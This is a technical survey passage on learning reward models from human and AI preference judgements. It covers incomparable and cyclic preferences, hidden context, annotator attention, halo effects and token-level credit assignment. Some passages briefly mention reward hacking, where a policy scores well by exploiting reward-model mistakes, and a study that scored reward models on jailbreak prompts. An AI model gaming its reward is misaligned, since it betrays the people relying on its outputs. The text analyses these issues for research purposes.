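In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) allow four answers to a comparison: A is better, B is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable because each is better in a different way. Their extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The scores for "A is better" and "B is better" depend on the sum of A's leads over B across the dimensions, while the score for "incomparable" grows with the spread of those leads.

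Two of the canal pairs show the difference. A's net lead is 0.8 in both, but in the first pair A leads by about 0.27 on each of the three dimensions, while in the second it leads by 2 on one, trails by 1.5 on another and leads by 0.3 on the third. With the sensitivity to conflict set at 1 and baseline scores of 0.5 for indifference and 0 for incomparability, the model predicts the answer "incomparable" 21% of the time for the first pair and 76% for the second.

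Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes training harder. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the gap between two scores, so it has no false low points where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more dimensions, no model can keep this property and also give the sensible answer in extreme cases. The label "incomparable" fits equally well whether A has the better text and B the better picture, or the other way round. Halfway between these two explanations, A and B are equal on both dimensions, which fits the label badly, so the loss is higher there than at either explanation.

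The label also doesn't identify which dimensions conflict. The model depends only on the sum and spread of the leads, so even unlimited labels can reveal only those two quantities. With two dimensions, the learner can recover both sets of scores up to the scale of the conflict, but not which set belongs to which dimension. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit the labels equally well, although the total is still recoverable. A developer would learn that text, picture and narration conflict, but not which answer has the better text. Drago and colleagues illustrate these theoretical results with a simple grid world, not with human judgements.

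### What a split vote can mean

Suppose 57 of 100 annotators choose A over B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal only the balance of the vote, not its cause. Everyone might lean slightly towards A and choose it 57% of the time. Alternatively, 57 people might always choose A and 43 always choose B. Or 14 people might prefer A while the other 86 have no preference and pick at random, adding 43 votes to each side.

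Depending on the case, a developer should average out the noise, personalise the model, or ask a better question. Two changes to the procedure would help developers tell the cases apart.

| Cause of the 57–43 split | Same annotator, asked twice, gives different answers | Two annotators give different answers | Annotators who would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared but noisy preference | 49% | 49% | 0% |
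| Two firm camps | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Mostly no preference | 43% | 49% | 86% |

Asking people the same question twice measures lasting disagreement between them, and letting them abstain measures how many have no answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer needs both measurements to get a complete picture of people's preferences. Their method assumes that people judge afresh each time, so annotators who remember their first answer would look more divided than they are. Abstentions also don't distinguish between ties, refusals and conflict. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data built to match their assumptions.

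### How consistent rankings produce a cycle

When dimensions disagree, pairwise comparisons among three outputs can form a cycle, which is impossible with only two. Suppose the canal answers A, B and C rank as follows:

| Dimension | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A | B | C |
| Image | B | C | A |
| Audio | C | A | B |

A judge who compares answers on text, image and audio, and prefers whichever wins on at least two, can have preferences that form a cycle. For example, A might beat B on text and audio, B might beat C on text and image, and C might beat A on image and audio. The judge then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even though the ranking on each dimension is consistent. No single score per answer can represent these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

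A group can produce the same cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example from voting theory, in which each third of a population holds one of these three rankings. If a third of annotators care only about text, a third only about images and a third only about audio, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

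*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives the exact condition for scores to exist. It uses log odds, $\ell_{AB} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance that A beats B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these equal the difference between the scores of A and B. Around any loop the differences cancel, so the log odds must sum to zero:

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

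Bradley–Terry scores can match the odds of every comparison if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of compared outputs. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work through a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. Each comparison has log odds of $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the sum is 2.08 and no scores match. The closest Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts even odds for every pair.

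The condition also rules out some data without cycles. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A must beat C 69% of the time for any scores to fit. If A beats C only 60% of the time, the majorities still give the order A, B, C, but no scores match the data exactly.

A judge who applies fixed weights never produces a cycle, because the weighted total is a single score. A strict order of priority also prevents cycles. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses such an order, labeling each pair by the first dimension on which the two answers differ. When the source material can answer the question, the order is whether the model attempted an answer, then faithfulness to the source, correctness and completeness. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. They also recorded which dimension decided each pair, information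 that an ordinary holistic label loses, but their labels don't show how the answers compared on lower-priority dimensions.

Cycles require a less orderly way of comparing outputs, such as counting the qualities each one wins on while ignoring the margins, or pooling votes from people with different priorities. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* reports that Chatbot Arena votes contain a larger cyclic part than sampling noise would produce, though uneven attention could also cause it.

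### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the dimension on which they judged. They prove that when labels depend on hidden context and the data cover all pairs evenly, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that measures an output's average chance of beating the other outputs.

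Suppose 60% of annotators judge the canal answers by text and rank them A, B, C, while the other 40% judge by image and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda count and so gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, although A won 60% of their comparisons. C causes the reversal, even though nobody ranks it first. If the developer had collected labels only on A and B, A would have scored higher.

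The Borda count also ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college applications. Most users are from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant benefit greatly from reading about it, but each of their labels counts the same as anyone else's. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these. But the fitted order does match the order of average benefit if the hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every output.

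Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the problem using Anthropic's public data set of chatbot comparisons. Annotators had judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The researchers then checked how often each reward model preferred the harmful response when the prompt was a jailbreak, meaning one written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Training labels and scoring | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
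|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of a predicted range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom of a predicted range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Mixing the labels produced a compromise that nobody had chosen. In the last two rows, the model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, and an answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range. Scoring answers by the bottom of the range cut the rate of harmful preferences by almost half compared with the ordinary score. Scoring them by the average of the same range did worse than the ordinary score, so the improvement came from scoring cautiously. But cautious scoring also penalises any answer on which annotators disagree, including one that one group values highly for good reason.

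The ranges can reveal context that nobody recorded. In the same type of model, the observed text explained 63% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 53% for the harmlessness labels, but only 41% for the mixture.

### Models that permit cycles

Developers can also stop using a single score. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that represents each output as a list of numbers and calculates the preference between two outputs from both lists. In the simplest version, each output is a point on a circle and beats any output less than half a turn clockwise from it. Three points a third of a turn apart reproduce the cycle of canal answers.

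The circle cannot represent an output that is simply better than the rest, because no point on it can beat all three of the others. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding more circles does not fully solve this. With any number of circles, there are some cycles for which the model cannot represent an output that beats every member. Their model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so a high enough score can outweigh any cycle. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, it outperformed both the plain score and the purely cyclic model, with a gain of 1.23% for the small language model Gemma-2B-it. The improvement was clearest on questions with several equally good answers.

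Training also needs a new goal, since no output in a cycle is best. Methods of this kind look for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. For the three canal answers, that policy would give each one a third of the time.

When preferences contain no cycles, a model that allows for them can be less accurate than one that gives each response a single score. With a single score, every comparison that involves A helps estimate A's quality, whereas an unrestricted model has to learn each pair separately. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives an example in which a true score exists. With $K$ responses and the same number of labels, the upper bound on the unrestricted model's error is about $\sqrt{K}$ times larger, or roughly 10 times for 100 responses. Larger errors give the policy more opportunities for reward hacking, scoring well by exploiting the reward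 model's mistakes. But the example compares upper bounds for an extreme case, and practical models that learn a shared representation also pool information between pairs.

### Settling for a compromise score

Xiao and colleagues argue that the ordinary method often behaves better than voting theory suggests. In many data sets, each pair has only one label. In that case, if an output wins all of its recorded comparisons, the fitted reward model gives it the highest score, even if the other outputs form a cycle.

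The winner in the recorded labels may not be the population's favourite. In the example with 60% text judges and 40% image judges, suppose a separate randomly chosen annotator labels each of the three pairs. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, while A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. The labels form a cycle in the remaining 24% of cases.

When a pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing them with the majority label before training. The fitted scores then rank outputs by how many others they beat, a method known in voting theory as the Copeland rule. With enough annotators per pair, A would come first in the example. However, this discards the margins, so a 51% majority counts as much as unanimity. In the three-way cycle, each answer beats one other, so all three still tie. Training only on pairs in which one output dominates would avoid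 such conflicts, but would also remove the evidence of how people make trade-offs.

### More detail, more disagreement to fit

A reward model scores an embedding, a representation that keeps only some of an output's details. If the embedding leaves out the audio, two answers that differ only in their narration get the same score. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss, which measures how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible, into two parts. Embedding loss comes from outputs that the embedding does not distinguish, and agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of scores could reproduce. They show that a richer embedding reduces embedding loss but can increase agreement cost.

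The two-to-one cycle is an example of this exchange. Suppose the representation cannot distinguish A from C. Taken together, A and C beat B half of the time, so the blurred data show even odds for every comparison, and equal scores fit them perfectly. All of the error is embedding loss. A representation that distinguishes all three answers removes the embedding loss but reveals the cycle. The best scores are still equal and still predict even odds, so the same amount of error is now agreement cost.

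Dong and colleagues measured both parts on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot dialogues. As the representations grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. A scorer can ignore extra detail, so with unrestricted scores and perfect fitting, adding detail could not raise the lowest achievable total. The intermediate optimum must therefore depend on how the researchers restricted, fitted or estimated the scores, rather than on detail alone. In practice, developers train the representation and the scorer together, and Dong and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee the best balance.

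## What annotators overlook when they compare large outputs

Annotators, like reward models, can miss details. Suppose canal answer A correctly explains when each gate opens, while B reverses the order in one sentence of a long explanation. An annotator who checked every sentence would strongly prefer A, but one who skimmed would see two clear explanations with similar pictures and might choose almost at random.

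### Close pairs and hidden pairs

Two outputs can be hard to compare because they are about equally good (a close pair) or because an important difference between them is easy to miss (a hidden pair). Votes on both can come out near 50–50. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing models the log odds that a judge chooses A over B as

$$\ell_{AB} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,\Delta^*_{AB}$$

The true gap, $\Delta^*$, is the difference in value the judge would find after taking in all the relevant information. Attention, $\beta$, determines how strongly that gap affects the choice. It has the same role as the slope in the earlier formulas, but it can differ from pair to pair. The default, $\eta$, covers other influences, such as the order of the answers or an appealing layout. The model draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, which assumes people gather information only while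 it is worth the effort.

If A wins 57% of the votes, the log odds are 0.3. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | True gap | Attention | Default | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | +0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A is much better, but judges mostly miss it | +3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| The answers are equally good, but A looks better | 0 | 1 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| B is much better, but judges mostly miss it, and A looks better | −3 | 0.1 | +0.6 | 0.3 |

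A Bradley–Terry fit assumes that annotators have no default and give every pair the same attention, so it always interprets the votes as in the first row. More votes would not help, because they measure only the log odds. Xing proves that the same is true of whole data sets, since for any set of true scores, even one that reverses the order, some combination of attention and defaults reproduces the votes exactly.

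The default can even give the worse answer a majority of the votes. If A leads by 3, attention is 0.1 and B's polished layout is worth 0.8, then A wins only 38% of the votes. A consistent preference for polish need not produce cycles, so Bradley–Terry scores could fit these votes perfectly and still rank B first.

### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

The fitted ranking can be wrong even if most annotators choose the better output in every comparison. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. Suppose B and C share a layout, which makes C's faults obvious beside B, and A has a different layout, which makes it harder to compare with either.

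| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Better output's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The log odds are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 5. When votes are near even and annotators compare each pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit is approximately a least-squares fit to the log odds. With C's score fixed at 0, it minimises

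$$(r_A - r_B - 1)^2 + (r_A - 1)^2 + (r_B - 5)^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2r_A - r_B = 2$ and $2r_B - r_A = 4$, so $r_A = 8/3$ and $r_B = 10/3$, which ranks B first even though it is the second-best output. The win rates in the table are too uneven for this approximation to be accurate, but an exact fit gives the same order, with 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. The exact fit predicts that A would beat B 47% of the time, although A won 60% of their comparisons.

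B comes first because it beats C so often. Its average win rate is 64%, compared with 60% for A, and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by this average (the Borda count) when every pair is compared equally often. The judges in the earlier Borda example had different priorities, but here they share the same values and only their attention varies between pairs. If attention were low but equal for every pair, the scores would shrink but keep their order.

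### How many labels a hidden difference needs

When votes are near even, the better output's win rate differs from 50% by about $\beta\Delta^*/4$. After $n$ labels, chance typically shifts the observed rate by about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The difference therefore stands out only when $n$ is well above

$$\frac{4}{\beta^2 (\Delta^*)^2}$$

Halving attention has the same effect as halving the gap, and either one quadruples the number of labels needed. If A leads by 3 and attention is 1, a single annotator picks A 95% of the time. At an attention of 0.1, a majority vote needs about 120 annotators to be right as often, and at 0.05 it needs about 480.

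Xing proves that no method can avoid this scaling, even one that uses the labels so far to choose each new pair. Choosing pairs by their uncertainty could make matters worse. If attention is zero and there is no default, the label is a coin flip and carries no information about the gap. The Bradley–Terry model would still favor collecting more labels on such pairs, because it treats a label as most informative when the odds are even.

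The time an annotator takes may carry some of the information that a choice leaves out about the size of a difference. Xing analysed 31,854 choices from an earlier experiment, in which 25 people picked which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice gave almost no information about how much closer one bar was (0.0001 bits), while the response time gave 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The same difference influenced some people's choices six times as strongly as others'.

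However, those participants could see everything relevant. An annotator who never notices the reversed gates may take just as long as someone comparing two equally good answers, and then response time would not distinguish pairs with an overlooked difference from pairs of similar quality.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Uneven attention generally produces log odds that do not sum to zero around a loop, so no set of scores can match them. Xing looked for this pattern in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 language models. Removing ties (31% of the votes) and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

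Even the best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. Sampling noise alone creates some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 data sets in which true scores did exist. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

The misfit is small, since using scores loses about 0.0034 bits per comparison, or 0.0013 after a correction for sampling noise. The result also weakens, to a p-value of 0.06, if ties count as half a win for each side. The excess was largest for coding prompts, which fits the idea that cycles appear where answers are hard to check. But it was absent for mathematics, where errors can be just as hard to spot. There were too few votes on each topic for a firm conclusion.

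Even a clear excess of cycles would not show that attention caused it. The result for each pair of models combines votes from many people on many prompts, and pooling alone can create cycles. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) offers this explanation for another data set, in which people judged which of two distorted images looked more like the original. The apparent cycles there may come from combining the judgements of people who are each consistent but see similarity differently.

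### Differences in several directions

Attention could vary partly because some pairs of outputs differ in more ways than others. *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2026) develops a version of rational inattention in which learning about several dimensions can be harder than learning about one.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, tested a related idea in an experiment on phone plan choices. They drew on a principle from psychology, which they trace to Tversky and Russo (1969), that options with a given gap in value are easier to compare when they are more alike. Each plan had two to four features, such as a monthly fee and a charge for data, and participants chose for a customer with known usage, so one plan was always cheaper. The researchers measured how far the features conflicted by dividing the net gap in value between two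 plans by the sum of their differences on each feature, ignoring direction. The ratio is 1 when one plan is at least as good on every feature, and falls towards 0 as the plans' advantages cancel out.

Across 662 pairs of plans, people who saw the same pair twice changed their answer about 5% of the time when the ratio was near 1. When the ratio was lowest, they changed their answer more than four times as often and also made more errors. Both results held after Shubatt and Yang controlled for the size of the net gap.

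The canal answers have a net gap of 0.8 and a total difference of 3.8, so the ratio is only 0.21. If the same net gap were spread evenly over the three dimensions, the ratio would be 1, and the phone-plan results suggest that judges would be more consistent. Every fee was on the screen in the phone-plan experiment, so people can see all the differences and still struggle to add them up. In Xing's model, this difficulty would also look like low attention.

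### Errors behind a confident tone

Annotators seem most likely to overlook factual errors, because finding them takes work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in AI-written text and another group to rate its overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

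They then told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the outputs for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. Crowdworkers also reported more errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew their own hypothesis, so their checks were not fully independent. But the crowdworkers were asked directly about factual errors, so their misjudgments can't be explained entirely by a failure to think about factual accuracy.

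In a later experiment, described in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers inserted one to three wrong names, dates or numbers into one of two long answers, leaving the style alone as far as possible. Three annotators compared each pair. They called 18% of the comparisons ties, and when they chose, they picked the more accurate answer 77% of the time. If annotators chose at random when they missed the errors, nearly half of all their choices between the two answers were guesses.

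Longer answers have more places where a reader can miss an error, but shorter answers are not always easier to evaluate. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested how accurately people evaluated single AI answers. When the AI was wrong, their estimated chance of a correct response was 54% for medium-length answers, 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones. Short answers may give readers too little reasoning to check.

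### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when a judge's impression of one quality, or of the whole output, influences ratings of other qualities. Hosking and colleagues found a clear case by showing annotators some responses that models had written for a different prompt. Such a response deserves a low rating for relevance, but it is no more likely to contain false statements or contradict itself. Annotators still marked these responses as worse on both counts, though they had been told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. They did not rate the responses worse for repetition or formatting.

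Halo can make a set of ratings less detailed than it looks. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports that, for conversations about films, annotators' ratings of results, interaction and competence merged into one overall impression of quality, while ratings of humanness, rapport and novelty stayed more distinct. Correlated ratings do not prove a halo, though, because a system that recommends better films may also converse better. The misplaced responses are stronger evidence of halo because the researchers knew which qualities should not have changed.

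An endorsement from a famous person can sway AI judges too. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding a line to say that a famous technology investor or entrepreneur backed a business model changed the AI's assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points.

It is unclear whether people or AI models show more halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo as the correlation that remained between ratings on different criteria after allowing for each essay's quality and each judge's severity. An initial comparison, which used different essays and criteria for people and AI, suggested that AI judges might have more. When Sunkavalli used the same essays and criteria for both, the median AI judge had less halo than either human rater (0.19 against 0.36 and 0.47 on one set of essays, and 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on another). Sunkavalli considers the question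 open because the result depends so heavily on the method.

### Whether one medium dominates

If an output has pictures and sound, one of them may determine the overall judgement. In *Scaling Audio-Visual Quality Assessment Dataset via Crowdsourcing*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 1,620 online video clips for overall, video and audio quality. The overall ratings were almost the same as the video ratings, even though people reported giving the sound 50% of their attention.

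The researchers conclude that visual quality dominates, but a breakdown of the ratings complicates this.

| Clips | Reported attention to audio | Overall rating compared with video rating | Overall rating compared with audio rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio much worse than video | 57% | −0.06 | +0.37 |
| Audio much better than video | 45% | +0.34 | −0.17 |

People said they paid more attention to whichever part was worse, but their overall rating stayed closer to the better part, even when the better part was the sound. The near-perfect match between overall ratings and video quality may partly reflect the choice of clips. Yang and colleagues note that few clips had badly distorted sound, so there was less variation in audio quality to affect the overall ratings. The same people also gave all the ratings, so their impression of one quality could have influenced how they rated the others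 (a halo effect).

*Omni-Judge* (2026) also concludes that visual precision defines preference, based on human ratings of clips from the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3. Veo 3 scored higher on video quality (4.49 against 4.32), and Sora 2 scored higher on audio quality (4.19 against 3.98). But two systems' average scores on separate dimensions cannot show which dimension decides an overall choice.

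Presentation can change which response people prefer even when the words stay the same. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had one group of people read pairs of chatbot responses and another group hear them in a synthetic voice. With about nine ratings per response in each group, the two groups preferred the same response for only 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Agreement was higher on prompts with clearer preferences. Longer responses received higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was more than a quarter smaller for listeners. Both groups favoured whichever response came second, an example of the default in Xing's model.

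AI judges of mixed outputs may lean towards text. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links their overreliance on language to a bias towards informative answers. A judge with this bias could prefer a detailed explanation of a canal lock that doesn't match the picture. According to *MJ1* (2026), one cause is that a judge that writes a long analysis before scoring gives less and less weight to the images as it writes. The paper's remedy is to have the judge describe the images first, then check each claim in the answers against those descriptions. Direct evidence is still limited, because most studies of such biases test how models generate answers, not how they judge them, as *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) notes.

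### Asking about one dimension at a time

A criterion-wise comparison directs the judge's attention to one quality. In *SyncReward* (2026), raters choose the video whose sound is better synchronised with the action. The instructions list what to check, such as whether footsteps and splashes start at the right moment. Raters should ignore sharpness, lighting, loudness and other visual or technical qualities, and treat equally well-synchronised videos as equal even if one looks far better.

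In Xing's terms, such a question should raise attention to the named dimension and reduce the default. The most direct tests use AI judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the AI judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects, which psychologists have documented in human ratings since 1920. Sunkavalli tested this practice with six inexpensive models that scored Brazilian exam essays on five criteria. Asking about each criterion in a separate request, instead of all five at once, cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 and lowered it for five of the six models.

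Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, found less benefit. They split texts into two groups by whether the human rating on a target dimension was similar to the human ratings on other dimensions. A judge that considered only the target dimension should agree with the human ratings equally well in both groups. The table gives the difference in correlation between the groups, averaged across four writing tasks and multiplied by 100, so lower numbers mean more independent judgements.

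| AI judge | All dimensions at once | One at a time | One at a time, told to ignore the others | One at a time, irrelevant reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.9 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.2 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.5 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 |

Asking separate questions clearly helped only one of the three models, and telling the judges to ignore other dimensions made almost no difference. Deleting remarks about other dimensions from each judge's written reasoning and then asking for a new score helped more, but some dependence remained.

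The test treats human ratings as correct, but those ratings may contain halo themselves. Li and Chaturvedi found that annotators agreed about equally well in both groups of texts, which they take as a sign that halo had little effect. But annotators who all made the same mistake would also agree. The study covers scores for single texts, so it does not show how much halo affects pairwise comparisons.

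Halo matters most when dimensions conflict, and developers need those pairs to tell the dimensions apart. Suppose an annotator compares only the realism of the canal pictures, on which A trails by 1.5. Without halo, the annotator chooses B 82% of the time. If 30% of the judgement comes from the overall gap of 0.27 in A's favour, that falls to 73%, and a developer would underestimate how much more realistic B's picture is. If A also trailed by 1.5 on text and audio, the same halo would not change the 82%.

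## Which passage earned the label: credit assignment in long texts

Even a careful comparison on accuracy alone does not record which sentence was wrong. The policy writes one token at a time, so the training algorithm has to divide the reward for a whole text among its tokens. This is the credit assignment problem, which also arises between a text and the picture beside it.

### How a reward on the last token spreads backwards

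Standard RLHF attaches the whole reward to the final token. For an output $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Many RLHF systems use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to pass this reward back to earlier tokens. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict from the text so far how much reward is still to come. With $V(s_t)$ for the prediction just before token $t$, the advantage of that token is

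$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\,\delta_{t'}, \qquad \delta_{t'} = r_{t'} + \gamma V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})$$

Here $\delta$ is the surprise at a token, meaning the reward that arrives there plus the change in predicted future reward. Each token gets credit for its own surprise and every later one, and the settings $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ (both at most 1) determine how quickly that credit fades with distance. The example below sets $\gamma$ to 1.

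Suppose an explanation of a canal has four sentences of 20 tokens each, and the third reverses the order of the gates. A correct sentence is worth 0.5 and a false one −0.5, so this explanation is worth 1.0. That is also the policy's average if it gets 75% of its sentences right. The table shows the advantage at the end of each sentence.

| Sentence | Worth | One reward at the end | A reward per sentence, λ = 1 | A reward per sentence, λ = 0.95 |
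|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 2, correct | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.01 |
| 3, gates reversed | −0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.66 |
| 4, correct | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

If the only reward comes at the end and the value model can't detect false sentences, the policy learns nothing from this explanation, because its total is what the value model predicted. If two sentences were false, the total would be 0, and with $\lambda$ at 1 every token would get an advantage of −1, including those in the two correct sentences.

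Separate rewards penalize the false sentence most and do not penalize the sentence after it for the error. Sentence 2 can still be penalized for the error, because PPO credits each token with the rewards that come after it. A lower $\lambda$ reduces this spillover.

The value model could solve the problem by itself if it learned to lower its prediction as soon as the gates were reversed, but it would have to learn this from final rewards alone. GRPO has no value model and gives every token in a response the same advantage.

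### Marking errors instead of choosing a winner

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could supply the missing rewards. In their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, annotators read one answer, highlight each passage that contains an error, and label the type of error.

The researchers used ambiguous factual questions, each with Wikipedia passages to answer from. They trained T5-large, a language model with fewer than a billion parameters, on 1,000 human-written answers. They then collected feedback on the model's answers to 2,853 more training questions.

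| Error type | Unit that gets a reward | Agreement between two annotators | Accuracy of the reward model | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sub-sentence (split at commas and semicolons) | 83% | 69.6% | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| Incomplete | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% | 0.3 |

The researchers chose these units after two annotators had labeled each of 300 answers. The annotators rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a given clause or sentence contained an error. Some of that agreement is due to chance. About half of the sub-sentences in the relevance training data had an error, so two annotators marking at random at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. Annotators called 75% of answers incomplete, so they would agree on completeness 62.5% of the time by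 chance.

Each error type has its own reward model. The relevance and factual models return −1 for each unit they classify as having an error and +1 for each unit they classify as having none. Both are only modestly accurate. The factual model is right 77.8% of the time, but 68% of the sentences in its training data had no error, so always predicting "no error" would be right about 68% of the time on similar data.

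Although the method was meant to replace comparisons, its completeness model learned from pairs of answers compared on that one criterion. Annotators had also written a corrected version of each answer. The researchers sampled four answers per question, checked which passage sentences each one drew on, and ranked the answers by how well those sentences matched the ones used in the corrected version. This gave 6,821 training pairs with no extra human labels.

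For the rival system, the same group of workers compared four answers to each question, two at a time, and could call a pair equal. After removing ties, the researchers trained a holistic reward model on 14,981 pairs, and it correctly predicted only 57.2% of the held-out comparisons. The completeness model scored 70.9%, and Wu and colleagues see the gap as evidence that overall judgements are more ambiguous and subjective. But the figures come from different tests, and only the holistic labels contain the noise of human choices, because a formula produced the completeness labels.

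### The combined reward

Fine-Grained RLHF keeps PPO and replaces the single final reward with

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

- The first sum runs over the $K$ error types, and the second over the $L_k$ units into which type $k$ divides the text.
- $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ equals 1 at the last token of unit $j$ and 0 everywhere else, so each reward arrives as soon as its unit ends.
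- $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the reward model's verdict on that unit, and $w_k$ is the weight of the error type.
- The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, applied token by token. The number $\beta$ sets its strength.

The first part of the formula gives a dense reward of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 at the end of a true, relevant sentence with no commas, and −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 if the sentence is relevant but false.

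Wu and colleagues tried several settings for each system and found that the best $\lambda$ was 0.99 for the holistic reward and 0.95 for the fine-grained one. With $\gamma$ at 1, a prediction error 100 tokens later keeps 37% of its weight when $\lambda$ is 0.99 and 0.6% when it is 0.95. The holistic reward comes at the end of the text, far from the opening sentence, while fine-grained rewards come close to the passages they score.

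### A test of location alone

The clearest evidence about location comes from the study's other task, which has only one type of error. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts without producing toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, an existing toxicity detector that scores a text from 0 to 1. The holistic version scored the finished text as $1 - \text{Perspective}(y)$. The sentence-level version rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score of the text so far:

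$$R_j = \text{Perspective}(y_1 \ldots y_{j-1}) - \text{Perspective}(y_1 \ldots y_j)$$

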